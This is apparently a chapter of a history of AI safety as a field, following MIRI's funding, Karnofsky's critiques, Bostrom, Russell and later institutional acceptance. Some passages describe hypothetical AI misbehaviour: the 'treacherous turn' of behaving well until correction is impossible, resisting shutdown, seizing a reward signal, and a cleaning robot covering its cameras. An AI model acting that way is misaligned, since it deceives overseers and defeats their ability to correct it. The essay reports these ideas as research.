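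By early 2011 the institute was spending about $500,000 a year, according to its staff. Yudkowsky earned about $80,000, the institute's president Michael Vassar $60,000, and the researcher Anna Salamon $36,000. The staff estimated that they had raised between $500,000 and $700,000 over the previous year, including $250,000 from Thiel, which would be between 36 and 50 per cent of the total. They had probably underestimated their income, though, and the same gift would be about 27 per cent of the income reported on the tax filing for 2010.

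The filings collected in ProPublica's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute Inc* give these totals, rounded to the nearest thousand dollars:

| Year | Donations | Total revenue | Expenses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | $756,000 | $915,000 | $645,000 |
| 2011 | $664,000 | $946,000 | $956,000 |
| 2012 | $1,006,000 | $1,634,000 | $1,314,000 |
| 2013 | $1,329,000 | $1,722,000 | $702,000 |

Most of the remaining income up to 2011 came from the Summit, which began to run a surplus in 2010. Thiel's foundation eventually gave $1,627,000 in all, according to MIRI's *Top Contributors*. Another important donor was Jaan Tallinn, a programmer who helped create Skype.

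No panel of specialists had to approve these gifts, so Yudkowsky's lack of a degree was no obstacle to getting them. But computer scientists could learn little about the quality of the institute's computer science from Thiel's and Tallinn's support.

### GiveWell's first impressions

Karnofsky first met the institute's supporters in 2007, the year he helped start GiveWell, which recommends charities based on evidence that they work. He found the subject fascinating and accepted that a powerful AI would not necessarily be friendly. He wrote in GiveWell's *Singularity Summit* (2010) that AI carried enormous risks and that it was a shame so many people laughed off the discussion.

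He nevertheless thought the institute was a poor choice for donors. He felt unqualified to judge its ideas, so he looked at who endorsed them, and hardly anyone with relevant expertise did. He later called this lack of endorsement the most important evidence he had at the time. He assumed that experts had strong counterarguments but weren't bothering to state them. Relying on others' views in this way is the passive kind of judgment in Tost's model of legitimacy.

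In the 2011 interview, Karnofsky asked the staff for something "impressive", such as patents, publications or a commercial product. They said they were trying to publish in academic journals. Yudkowsky had once been designing a programming language called Flare, which might have impressed people, but he dropped it after deciding it was the wrong problem. The staff were wary of patents and products because anything generally useful for building advanced AI could help somebody build an unfriendly one first.

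Karnofsky suggested that the institute sell something harmless, such as speech recognition or translation software. The proposal was sensible, although a handful of people with a budget of $500,000 a year would have struggled to compete with Google. The institute's caution was reasonable if its beliefs about AI were right, but it put the institute at a disadvantage. As an outsider, it lacked the kind of distinguished record that allows a laboratory to ask the public to trust its unpublished work.

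The staff did offer two endorsements. One was from Thiel, and the other was from Tallinn, who they said had spent several days searching the San Francisco Bay Area for a good rebuttal, found none, and become a donor. Tallinn offered an endorsement from within the field in an exchange with Karnofsky that GiveWell (2011) published. He quoted Moshe Looks, who led Google's work on general AI, as telling AI developers to listen to Yudkowsky "even if it's annoying to admit that he's right". Looks was much closer to a credentialed ally than either donor, but he was one person speaking at a sympathetic conference.

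### The 2012 critique of the institute's competence

In 2012 Karnofsky published a long critique of the institute on LessWrong. He recommended that people stop giving to the institute, and that those who cared about human extinction put their money in a fund until a better organisation appeared. The people who read a draft of the critique included Muehlhauser, by then the institute's director, and Dario Amodei, who later co-founded the AI company Anthropic.

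In about half of the critique, Karnofsky assessed the quality of the institute itself. He thought its arguments were weak for an organisation that existed partly to persuade people. He also repeated his complaint about endorsements. Thiel and Kurzweil gave the institute some prestige, but he had heard both speak and suspected that they disagreed with its main claims. Thiel seemed to want faster innovation in general, which is hard to reconcile with expecting AI to be catastrophic by default.

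Karnofsky also objected that the institute seemed to avoid tests of its ability. It hoped to solve a problem that humanity's survival might depend on, yet it had published little for its size and set few goals that anyone could measure it by. Its staff spent much of their time writing blog posts and training people to be rational.

The training also bothered him because staff and supporters seemed to believe they were more rational than other people, and he saw no good evidence for this. He had read most of the Sequences and enjoyed them, but pointed out that someone can write well about basketball without being able to play it. The belief could do harm, because people who think their critics are less rational have little reason to improve their own arguments. Muehlhauser later found a similar attitude among advocates of cryonics and nanotechnology.

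Finally, in 2009 somebody stole $118,803 from the institute, about 22 per cent of its $541,080 budget for the year. Karnofsky considered this a major failure of hiring or financial controls, and he had seen no satisfactory public account of what happened.

These complaints depend on reputation to different degrees. The lack of endorsements is purely a reputational cue, since it reflects only what other people thought. The theft and the low output are direct evidence about the institute's management, and would have looked just as bad at a university. The demand for achievements lies in between, because a professor could have met it more easily, but it was also open to anyone who could write a good program or prove a theorem. Karnofsky wrote that he saw no qualifications or achievements suited to the task, but he did not object to Yudkowsky's schooling.

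### How the institute answered

Muehlhauser accepted most of the criticism of the organisation. He agreed that its arguments were often vague, and said that it lacked endorsements partly because it hadn't tried very hard to get them. He argued that it had put recruitment before research because it lacked the several million dollars a year and the exceptional mathematicians that a serious research team would need.

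He was harsher than Karnofsky about management. When someone suggested that recent improvements had depended on new money, he replied that a donor database, a strategic plan and expense tracking were all in *Nonprofits for Dummies*. After taking over, he phoned the institute's advisers, and most told him that nobody there had ever asked for their advice. He also conceded that he and his colleagues had often overestimated their rationality.

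In the discussion under Muehlhauser's *Reply to Holden on the Singularity Institute* (2012), a member of the institute explained that the board had disclosed the theft even though it expected donors to punish it for doing so. The board did this partly because it felt it owed donors honesty and partly because embezzlers tend to move from one charity to the next until somebody reports them. This explanation answered any suspicion of a cover-up but did not excuse the weak controls. The institute still had no outside audit of its accounts, and Muehlhauser was interviewing bookkeepers. Yudkowsky wrote that he had never claimed to be good at managing people and had kept trying to get others to do it.

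### Friendly AI, tools and agents

In the other half of his critique, Karnofsky argued that an AI built to pursue a "Friendly" goal would still be extraordinarily dangerous. Even if the institute produced a proof that its design was safe, and 100 of the world's best-qualified people checked it, he put the chance of disaster at more than 90 per cent, because complicated plans usually fail when nobody can test them first. Cryptographers have often proved a system secure and then found that the proof was wrong, or that they had proved the wrong thing.

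He thought that there was a safer way to build AI, which the institute had ignored. Google Maps compares possible routes, scores them and shows the best one to the driver, who can take it or not. Karnofsky called such a program a tool. An agent would do the same calculation but then act on the result itself:

- **Tool:** calculate which action would best achieve the aim, then explain that action to the user.
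- **Agent:** calculate which action would best achieve the aim, then carry it out.

Almost all software could run as a tool, so Karnofsky expected very advanced AI to work the same way. A tool would not want anything and would have no reason to deceive its user. It could even help researchers design a safe agent. He argued that the institute, by assuming advanced AI had to be an agent, was encouraging people to build the more dangerous kind.

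Yudkowsky answered this part himself. He argued that a tool stops looking simple once somebody tries to write the program. There are too many possible actions for the machine to check them all, so it has to take shortcuts, which affect the plan it finds. The user may then be unable to check the plan. If a machine recommends a DNA sequence as a cure for cancer, people can't tell by looking at the sequence what the resulting protein will do.

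It is also unclear what the machine should aim for when it chooses its answer. If it aims for accurate predictions, it may choose ones that come true because somebody believed them. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from a LessWrong reader, in which a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease. The machine replies that the patient will certainly die soon. The patient despairs and commits suicide, which makes the prediction correct and gets rid of the disease at no cost.

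He also denied that the institute had been negligent. He noted that researchers such as Marvin Minsky and John McCarthy had thought about advanced AI without concluding that tools were the obvious answer, and that plenty of ordinary software acts without a user's approval, including the software that corrects a car's skid. He thought designers of both tools and agents would need the same specialists in what can go wrong, and the institute was trying to gather them.

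Yudkowsky showed that a tool could be dangerous, but not that it would be as dangerous as an agent. Karnofsky had only claimed that tools were much safer, and a person who has to carry out a tool's bad plan at least gets a chance to notice that it is bad. Muehlhauser's stronger objection was that agents are more useful, so even if the first six teams were careful enough to build only tools, the seventh might build an agent.

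Karnofsky had already considered this, writing that anyone reckless enough to release an untested agent to win a race would not stop to apply a theory of Friendliness either. That was a good criticism of the institute's plan, but in making it he conceded that people might build agents anyway. AI companies have since done so, often by giving question-answering language models the means to act. Karnofsky was therefore right that programmers can often separate answering from acting, though they have not always wanted to, as Muehlhauser predicted.

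Karnofsky's remaining objection was that the institute's story needed too many things to be true at once. If an argument has six independent steps, each with an 80 per cent chance of being right, the chance that all of them are right is

0.8⁶ ≈ 0.26

He thought the distinction between Friendly and Unfriendly goals was more than 90 per cent likely to prove irrelevant. Specialised programs might first change the world so much that early theories about general AI became useless, like an attempt to design Facebook before the internet existed.

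Muehlhauser replied that the case did not depend on a sudden jump in intelligence or on one particular design. He argued that machines would eventually do most tasks because they are easy to copy and improve, that it is hard to make them do exactly what people want, and that research could improve the odds. This version has fewer weak points but is much less specific, and as Karnofsky pointed out, it made it harder to say why this institute should get the money.

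A professor making the same argument would have faced all these objections. Karnofsky admitted that they did not amount to a tight case, partly because, he said, the institute's claims were too vague to refute properly. Yudkowsky's position as an outsider may have contributed to this vagueness, since no referee had ever made the institute state its premises and defend them one at a time.

Karnofsky's critique did no obvious harm to the institute's finances. Donations rose by about half in 2012 and by another third in 2013. They might have risen faster without it, but he had published it only on LessWrong, where many readers already supported the institute. One of them said the post mainly summarised doubts that people there had been raising for years, while another found it very persuasive. Karnofsky later changed his mind about the danger, and the foundation he ran gave the institute a grant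 in 2016.

### Staying outside the universities

Yudkowsky had little choice about working outside academia at first. A university post would have required about ten years of study, mostly on other subjects, and then a department that wanted the topic. Muehlhauser argued that independence also had advantages. The institute could pursue research that universities found weird, and it could recruit through a Harry Potter story, a method that a university department would not have approved.

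Muehlhauser compared the Singularity Institute with the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom directed. Bostrom's group had a famous university's name, many peer-reviewed papers and a book on global catastrophes from Oxford University Press. The group's existence shows that at least one university would accept research on human extinction. But by mid-2012 it had focused on AI for only about nine months, and it had recently hired one of the Singularity Institute's research associates. The outsiders had therefore done some of the early work and found some of the people before the university group made AI its priority.

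Independence also made it easy for the institute to leave its ideas unwritten. Muehlhauser said in 2012 that Bostrom's forthcoming book on superintelligence would cover very little of what the two groups had worked out in conversation. He meant to show how much they knew, but other researchers can't check, cite or teach from a conversation. Twelve years after its founding, the institute was relying on an Oxford professor to write the clearest account of its subject.

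Some experts still engaged with Yudkowsky's ideas. By 2012 the leading AI textbook, by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, discussed his work and had three and a half pages on Friendly AI and the risks of AI. Marcus Hutter, an academic who had described an ideal intelligent machine in precise mathematics, accepted after talking to the institute's staff that the machine would seize control of its own reward signal. Hutter's case suggests that AI researchers would listen to an amateur who could point to a specific flaw in an equation, but the institute had few other results of that kind.

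It began to produce more of them after the critique. In November 2012 it held a workshop that led to new work in mathematical logic, which Paul Christiano, a graduate student at Berkeley, later developed. In October 2013 Karnofsky asked the staff about their strategy, in a conversation that Open Philanthropy (2013) published. Muehlhauser was inviting technical researchers to more workshops and experimenting with grant applications. Yudkowsky said he needed to describe the open problems in Friendly AI as quickly as possible, and that he might put the first draft on Facebook.

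## How AI safety entered universities and laboratories, 2014 to 2022

In 2013 few computer scientists publicly supported MIRI or its claim that a very capable AI could be catastrophic. By 2022 the University of California, Berkeley had a research centre for the problem, and the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind employed people to work on it. Yudkowsky still had no degree, and the basic argument was much the same. But better-known people were now making it, often in terms AI researchers already used, and AI had improved greatly.

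### Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

The Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence* in July 2014. Like Yudkowsky, he argued that a very intelligent machine could have almost any goal and would usually resist being switched off. He called the first claim the orthogonality thesis.

Bostrom argued that a machine with bad goals would have a reason to behave well while people could still correct it, and to stop once they couldn't. He called this the treacherous turn. If he was right, good behaviour in testing would be poor evidence that a machine was safe. He went through many ways of controlling such a machine, by limiting what it could do or shaping what it wanted, and found problems with most of them.

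Readers of Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays already knew many of the arguments in Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014). Holden Karnofsky skimmed the book before it came out and thought its message was very similar to MIRI's, though more clearly and carefully stated. MIRI had made the same arguments without much success, so he expected AI researchers to ignore or pan the book.

Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) got a great deal of favourable attention, some of it from public figures. *Taking superintelligence seriously* (Brundage, 2015) reviewed it approvingly in the academic journal *Futures*. MIRI's *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014) suggests that the book had heavily influenced the warnings of Elon Musk, who runs Tesla and SpaceX, and the physicist Stephen Hawking. But Hawking had signed a newspaper article about superintelligent machines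 in the spring of 2014, before the book appeared.

Some critics attacked the idea without engaging with the argument. In *The Myth Of AI*, which the website Edge published in November 2014, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier compared the expectation of superintelligence to a religious belief in the end of days. He also argued that cheap assassination drones would be just as deadly whether teenagers or a computer program sent them, so society should worry about the drones and not the program. This is sensible advice about drones, but it doesn't answer Bostrom's argument that a superintelligent machine would be dangerous because it could find methods nobody had thought to guard against. MIRI replied that some people in the Edge discussion had probably not had time to read Bostrom's book.

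### Stuart Russell's version

Stuart Russell, a professor of computer science at Berkeley, joined the same discussion on Bostrom's side. His textbook with Peter Norvig had cited Yudkowsky in 2009, so Russell's interest predated Bostrom's book. He had read Yudkowsky's work even though Yudkowsky had no degree.

AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell's description of AI risk* quotes Russell's core argument, that the concern is "not spooky emergent consciousness but simply the ability to make high-quality ...". Designers give a machine a utility function, which scores possible outcomes, and that function may not match what people value. A sufficiently capable machine will also try to keep itself running and acquire resources, because both help it do its task.

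Russell added a point about optimisation that any engineer could check. If an objective depends on only some of the variables a machine controls, the machine will often push the others to extreme values. Suppose that it divides 100 units of water between a factory and a town, and that its objective counts only the factory's output:

maximise f(x), where x + y = 100

Here x is the factory's water and y is the town's. If more water always means more output, the best solution is x = 100 and y = 0, even if the last unit adds almost nothing to output. The town gets no water because the designers left it out of f, not because the machine is hostile to it.

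AI researchers had usually left the choice of utility function to others and worked on better ways to maximise it. Russell told them that choosing the function was part of their job. He compared it to containment, which nuclear fusion researchers regard as a normal part of their field. He also suggested inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine watches what people do and works out what they are trying to achieve. A household robot might learn that its owner wants coffee in the morning by watching the owner's routine, without coming to want coffee itself.

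Even a sceptic about superintelligence could work on that problem, because ordinary household robots would need the same ability. *Stuart Russell argues for a new approach to AI risk* (2014), from Cambridge University's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), quotes Russell as asking only for "a convincing argument pointing to a more-than-infinitesimal possibility" of disaster, not for proof. Such an argument is enough to justify some research, but not to determine how much.

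### Puerto Rico and the open letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit founded the year before, brought AI researchers to Puerto Rico for a weekend. The institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) lists an organising committee that included Russell, Norvig, DeepMind's three founders, and Francesca Rossi, then president of the main international AI conference. Journalists could not attend, and participants agreed not to share one another's remarks without permission, so researchers who feared looking foolish could discuss the subject at little risk.

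The organisers scheduled economics and the prospects for human-level AI before superintelligence, which came up late on the second full day. Bostrom and Musk gave talks in that session, and Yudkowsky sat on the panel afterwards. Nobody from MIRI gave a scheduled talk, but Jaan Tallinn, one of its main donors, paid part of the cost of the event.

An open letter followed, which called for research to make AI "robust and beneficial" and said that AI systems "must do what we want them to do". According to the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), the signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun, three leaders of deep learning, which trains large networks of simple units on a lot of data. Yudkowsky signed too. The American AI association's magazine printed *Research Priorities* and noted that nearly 7,000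 people had signed the letter by then, many of them Fellows of the association.

The letter did not mention superintelligence or human extinction, and it traced the subject to a panel that the AI association ran in 2008 and 2009, not to MIRI. It was so broad that signing it implied little about what someone thought of Bostrom's argument. But it made the general subject respectable, and a young researcher could now point to Hinton's name when asked why anyone would work on it.

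Musk gave the institute $10 million within two weeks of the conference. Siegel (2015), in *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, quotes him: "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important." He had been worried for some time and was already an adviser to the Cambridge centre, so the letter probably did not change his mind, but it may have persuaded him that there were now respectable people to give the money to. CSER (2015) reported that most of the donation would go to technical research.

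Nearly 300 teams and individuals applied in the first round, and the review panel funded 37 projects. Open Philanthropy, the foundation that Karnofsky ran, added $1,186,000 to the $6 million available from Musk's gift because it thought the panel would otherwise have to reject good proposals. It considered this the first grants programme explicitly intended for mainstream academic work on the subject. The winners included Benja Fallenstein of MIRI, Russell and Paul Christiano, so a panel of specialists had judged at least one MIRI proposal worth funding.

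The programme was less successful with deep learning, the most active part of AI. Some strong applicants from leading institutions withdrew between rounds, and Open Philanthropy suspected the small grants were part of the reason. The organisers had told finalists that proposals under $100,000 had a better chance, and researchers in a busy laboratory may not think a grant of that size is worth a long application.

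### How Karnofsky changed his mind

Karnofsky's 2016 account, published by Open Philanthropy, is the best record of a funder changing course. In 2012 he still assumed that the real experts were outside MIRI and had unstated rebuttals to its arguments. His best guess was that these rebuttals were related to his own distinction between tools and agents.

In January 2014 he and his colleagues began asking a few AI researchers for their views. By June he guessed that people were neglecting the problem without a good reason. After *Superintelligence* came out, he found the published criticisms weak and saw no AI researcher using his argument about tools. Friends in the field also told him that many of the book's points were new to their colleagues, so those colleagues could not have been withholding rebuttals.

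Accounts from people who had been at the Puerto Rico conference convinced him that there were no strong hidden counterarguments, though he did not read the open letter as an endorsement of Bostrom. He concluded that no established field had the relevant expertise, because the problem mixes technical and social questions that no branch of computer science had a practical reason to study. Hugh DeHaven had found a similar gap between medicine and engineering.

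This reasoning was sound, because experts' failure to endorse a claim they have not thought about is little evidence of whether it is true. But it only removed an objection, since researchers who had never considered the problem had not accepted it either. Karnofsky also relied on friends and on reports from a conference whose organisers had chosen the guests, so he may have missed people who had a rebuttal and no interest in attending.

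His other reasons included progress in AI. Reinforcement learning trains a program by rewarding the results of its actions, which suggested to him that an agent might be easier to build than a tool. Deep learning produces systems whose workings are very hard to inspect, so a user might not be able to check a tool's plan before carrying it out. Both developments made his main objection to MIRI seem weaker, regardless of who argued against it. He had also come to think better of effective altruism and of risky long-term projects, and MIRI had become better run.

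He concluded that he should worry less when an argument lacks expert endorsements, and give more weight to arguments that the relevant people in effective altruism took seriously. So he still relied on reputation, but partly on that of a different group.

### Problems that researchers could work on

In June 2016 six researchers published *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*. MIRI (2016) lists them as Dario Amodei and John Schulman of OpenAI, Christopher Olah and Dan Mané of Google, Jacob Steinhardt of Stanford, and Christiano, who was then at Berkeley. They wrote about accidents with machine learning systems, and illustrated most of the problems with a cleaning robot:

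- **Side effects:** the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- **Reward hacking:** if its reward depends on not seeing any mess, it covers its cameras.
- **Scalable oversight:** it has to learn to throw away sweet wrappers but keep a dropped phone, without asking its owner about every object.
- **Safe exploration:** it can experiment with ways of mopping, but must not put a wet mop in an electrical socket.
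- **Distributional shift:** habits that it learned in an office may be dangerous in a factory.

The paper says that researchers can discuss such accidents productively without invoking extreme scenarios, which can make the discussion too speculative. Yet a machine that covers its cameras to get a reward has the same basic fault as the machines Bostrom described, on a much smaller scale. A doctoral student could build a simulated robot, watch it cheat and try to stop it, which nobody had been able to do with Yudkowsky's paperclip machine.

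That August Russell opened the Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence at Berkeley, with about $5.5 million over five years from Open Philanthropy. Unlike MIRI, the centre could offer doctoral places, a famous supervisor and a degree that other departments would recognise. Frickel and Gross would expect this to matter a great deal, because it introduced the subject to AI students who might join the field.

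The companies found a commercial use for some of the research. In 2017 Christiano, Amodei and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind taught a simulated robot to do a backflip. People compared about 900 pairs of short video clips and chose the clip in each pair that looked more like a backflip, and the program learned from their choices what to aim for. OpenAI later used the same approach to make its language models follow instructions. Managers could now value these researchers for improving products, regardless of their own views on superintelligence.

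Russell also wrote a popular book, *Human Compatible*, in 2019. A reviewer on the blog Slate Star Codex valued it partly as proof that top scientists now considered AI safety worth writing books about (*Book Review*, 2020). *Superintelligence* had previously served that purpose, but its author was a philosopher. The reviewer was half joking, but clearly thought that an author's professional position could persuade people who would never check the argument.

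### Open Philanthropy reviews MIRI's research

By 2016 Open Philanthropy accepted that the problem mattered and had to decide whether MIRI was good at solving it. MIRI submitted five recent papers or results. Four concerned logical uncertainty, and the other concerned software that can reason reliably about software like itself. Logical uncertainty is uncertainty about things that follow from what you already know but that you haven't had time to work out. For example, a distant digit of pi is fixed, but someone who hasn't calculated it should give each possible digit a probability of about one in ten. Standard probability theory doesn't allow this, because it gives every provable statement a probability of 1 even before anyone has worked out the proof.

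Open Philanthropy had asked for work by MIRI's newer staff to learn what additional researchers would achieve. Two of its four technical advisers (Christiano, Steinhardt, Olah and Amodei) reviewed each of the four written papers. It also hired seven computer science professors and one graduate student as outside reviewers. The fifth result was still confidential, so only Christiano and Daniel Dewey, an Open Philanthropy staff member, assessed it. Dewey spent about 100 hours trying to understand MIRI's research plans, and the staff and advisers then met for a day to discuss their findings.

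The reviewers thought most of the work was nontrivial but unimpressive. The advisers compared the total output to what an intelligent graduate student without a supervisor might produce in one to three years, and thought a supervised student would do much better. They also doubted that solving MIRI's research problems would be crucial to making AI safe, especially if very powerful AI came from deep learning within 20 years.

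Open Philanthropy had considered giving MIRI $1.5 million a year for two years, enough to pay for four to six more researchers, but instead gave $500,000 for one year. It did so partly because it was unsure of its own judgment and partly to recognise that MIRI had been describing the value alignment problem in depth since 2001, when hardly anyone else was. The sum was close to what it expected to give good, though not the best, academics in the field.

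The funder also criticised MIRI's manner as idiosyncratic and undiplomatic, and mentioned unprofessional behaviour by staff. It believed that MIRI's manner had often made mainstream AI researchers more dismissive of the problem, or reluctant to work on it for fear of being associated with MIRI. Its review is some of the best evidence that the founders put recruits off, because the funder was giving MIRI money and had advisers in machine learning. But the review names nobody who stayed away, and the funder blamed MIRI's conduct rather than Yudkowsky's schooling.

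The reviewers knew who had written the papers. One who had looked at other MIRI papers wrote that the researchers were "smart guys" with "no real computer science sensibilities". That could be prejudice against outsiders or a fair description of the papers, and the same reviewer was enthusiastic about the general area. The advisers had also just written *Concrete Problems* and may have preferred their own kind of research. Christiano, who had collaborated with MIRI, tended to be the most optimistic of them.

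### What MIRI predicted

Nate Soares, MIRI's director, had written down in advance how he thought the outside reviewers would react. Soares (2016), in *Comments on the Open Philanthropy Project's Anonymized Reviews*, published his estimates:

| Paper | Chance of "good" | Chance of "meh" | Chance of "bad" | What the outside reviewers thought |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Inductive Coherence* | 20% | 60% | 20% | Unexcited |
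| *Asymptotic Convergence* | 8% | 57% | 35% | Added little; one found gaps in a proof |
| *Optimal Predictors* | 25% | 35% | 40% | Very mixed, counting the advisers |
| *Proof-Producing Reflection* | 10% | 65% | 25% | Technically impressive |

If each paper had one outside reviewer, these figures would imply 0.63 "good" verdicts in all. Soares was right to expect a poor reception, but he gave the one paper that impressed its reviewer only a 10 per cent chance of doing well. He had also said he would be quite surprised if anyone called the result in *Asymptotic Convergence* incorrect. A reviewer then wrote that its proof treated some random quantities as fixed, and that the result could not be relied on until someone repaired the proof. Soares conceded that the proof was a bit lax, and a colleague posted clarifications.

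MIRI had two explanations for its low expectations. Soares said that MIRI deliberately chose problems that did not suit the usual methods of computer science, because academics were already likely to solve the others. Yudkowsky, in comments written before the reviews, argued that the most useful ideas would have very simple cores, and that a reviewer who hadn't struggled with the problem for years would think such ideas obvious.

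Either explanation could be true of good research, but bad research can also look obvious or unfamiliar. MIRI also told Open Philanthropy that the reviewers would probably be unimpressed whether or not it had made progress. If so, their verdict was weak evidence against MIRI, but outsiders had hardly any way to tell whether the work was good. George Combe had similarly argued that anatomists could not judge phrenology fairly. Soares was much more open to correction than Combe, though. He agreed with many of the reviewers' points and published his failed predictions along with the successful ones.

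In its public reply, MIRI called the reviews "generally negative" and the criticisms reasonable. It added that two of the papers had led to a better result. One described a way to keep probabilities consistent with the logical relations between statements, so that, for instance, the probabilities of two incompatible claims never add up to more than 1. The other described a way to learn from patterns, such as those in the digits of pi. The simplest versions of the two methods did not work together, and the attempt to combine them produced a more general method called logical induction, which was the confidential fifth result.

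### The later grants

In October 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years. The main new evidence in MIRI's favour was one very positive review of its work on logical induction. The anonymous reviewer was interested in AI safety and had an outstanding reputation in machine learning, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone of that standing who was so excited about MIRI's work. Open Philanthropy was still sceptical, based on most of its advisers' opinions, but it had also made more grants in the field by then and worried less that a large one would look like a strong endorsement.

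The larger grant was partly due to better work, since logical induction was a stronger result than the earlier papers. The foundation also cited the reviewer's reputation as one of its reasons. A credentialed ally mattered a lot to MIRI because so few other people could judge the work.

Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2019)* (2019) records a further $2,652,500 over two years and mentions a grant of $7,703,750 in 2020. The four grants total about $14.6 million. A committee for supporting effective altruism set the size of the 2019 grant by combining its members' judgments, so the increase shows that MIRI had gained standing in that movement, but not that it had gained standing among computer scientists.

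### Which arguments researchers liked

Gates and Burns (2022), in *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling*, asked machine learning researchers to rate eight introductions to AI safety. They chose people at random from the authors of papers at three leading conferences in 2021. About 28 took part, and all of them read or watched all eight pieces. They rated how much they liked each one, how much they agreed with it and how informative it was, on scales from 1 to 7. The table gives the resulting ranks, with ranges for pieces that scored about the same:

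| Author | Liked | Agreed with | Informative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jacob Steinhardt | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Vael Gates | 2 | 2–5 | 2 |
| Sam Bowman | 3–5 | 2–5 | 3 |
| John Schulman | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Stuart Russell | 3–5 | 2–5 | 4–7 |
| Paul Christiano | 6–7 | not ranked | 4–7 |
| Ajeya Cotra | 6–7 | 6–7 | 4–7 |
| Joe Carlsmith | 8 | 6–7 | 8 |

Steinhardt, Bowman and Schulman were machine learning researchers writing for their colleagues. Cotra and Carlsmith worked at Open Philanthropy, and Carlsmith, a philosopher, gave a talk about AI systems that seek power. People in effective altruism tended to like Cotra's piece and Carlsmith's talk. Several of the researchers said they wanted to hear from AI researchers and disliked philosophical arguments and talk of extinction.

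Two of the ranks don't fit the idea that AI researchers listen only to other AI researchers. Gates was not an AI researcher and came second, although the participants knew that Gates was running the survey and would be paying them. Christiano had excellent technical credentials, but his piece was among the least liked. Russell, the most eminent of the eight, ranked in the middle with his 2014 reply on Edge.

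The pieces also made different claims. LessWrong readers discussing *What AI safety materials do ML researchers find compelling* pointed out that Steinhardt's posts barely mentioned alignment and made no explicit claim about existential risk. Researchers may have liked his posts because there was less to dispute. Nobody asked the researchers whether a piece had changed their minds, and they all received the pieces in the same order, so the earlier ones may have affected the ratings of the later ones.

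One reader proposed repeating the study with the authors' names swapped. Gates agreed that status seemed important but doubted they would have the time, money and access to researchers to try it. The study also included nothing by Yudkowsky or Bostrom, so it doesn't show what researchers would have thought of the founders' own writing.

### Allies, clearer writing or better AI

*Superintelligence* is the closest thing to a test of whether Yudkowsky's reputation hurt the reception of his argument, because Bostrom, an Oxford professor, made much the same argument and got a far better reception. But Bostrom also wrote more clearly, and he published two years after deep learning had transformed image recognition. Karnofsky gave most weight to the book's reception and the lack of rebuttals, and listed deep learning among his other reasons. He did not say how much of the reception was due to Bostrom's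 standing rather than his clearer writing.

Better AI was probably necessary for the field to form. Norbert Wiener and I. J. Good had ample standing in the 1960s, but no field followed. *Concrete Problems* was clearer than earlier writing partly because progress in deep learning had provided something definite to write about. But AI was already improving quickly in 2013, when Karnofsky found most of the researchers around him uninterested. Allies seem to have mattered most for how quickly the field changed after that, and for who received funding. In 2016 Open Philanthropy committed more than twice as much a year to Russell's new centre as to MIRI, which had been working on the problem for over a decade.

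Eric Horvitz and Bart Selman, both eminent insiders, chaired the AI association's panel of 2008 and 2009, which looked at the long-term future of AI just before deep learning took off. If Open Philanthropy was right that the 2015 grants programme was the first to offer mainstream academics money to work on the subject, that offer came six years after the panel. Both men also helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference, and funding arrived within two weeks of it.

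## AI safety's academic standing since 2023

The 2015 open letter that Geoffrey Hinton signed did not mention extinction. In May 2023 he left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. Later that month he signed a one-sentence statement, along with Yoshua Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement, quoted in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (Field, 2025), was that "Mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war.

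Bostrom and Russell had already given the argument academic credibility, but Hinton and Bengio had helped to invent deep learning, so critics could not easily say they didn't understand the technology. In 2024 *Science* published *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, which Hinton and Bengio wrote with 23 others, including Russell. The paper gave AI safety a conventional form of academic legitimacy, since eminent professors wrote it and a leading journal published it.

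Leading AI researchers still disagree about the risk of catastrophe. Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Bengio, puts the chance at less than 1 per cent. The 2023 statement gave no reasons, so it is hard to tell from a signature which of the founders' arguments the signer accepts.

### Governments and outside evaluators

Governments responded within months. *AI going rogue?* (Bareis, Ackerl and Heil, 2026), a critical review of the assumptions behind these warnings, reports that the extinction statement appeared in a speech to the European Parliament and that Bengio later chaired one of the groups drafting the European Commission's code of practice for AI. Britain held an international summit in November 2023 and set up an AI Safety Institute to test new models. The United States set up its own institute, and Paul Christiano, who had once developed MIRI's work on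 logic, became its head of safety.

Both institutes have since dropped "safety" from their names, becoming the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States. Officials had never agreed on what the word meant. In *Contesting AI Safety*, Wang (2024) compares a White House blueprint, which used it to cover discrimination and faulty products, with a California bill about mass casualties. At the British summit, Vice President Kamala Harris asked whether a faked explicit photograph was not "existential" for the woman it showed. A government can therefore fund AI safety without accepting Yudkowsky's arguments.

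AI companies have begun to give outside evaluators internal access. METR, a non-profit that tests advanced models, began as a project of a research centre that Christiano founded. On 15 October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that six METR staff would have access similar to its own employees'. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. In November OpenAI announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research and two other groups in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. The four groups can publish independently, although OpenAI may remove confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

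In Suchman's terms, this legitimacy is mostly pragmatic. A company under pressure from regulators needs outsiders to vouch for its models, and METR and Apollo have staff who know how to test them. No university had to approve either group. The companies also decide whom to admit, so an invitation from them is weaker evidence of respect than one from somebody with nothing to gain.

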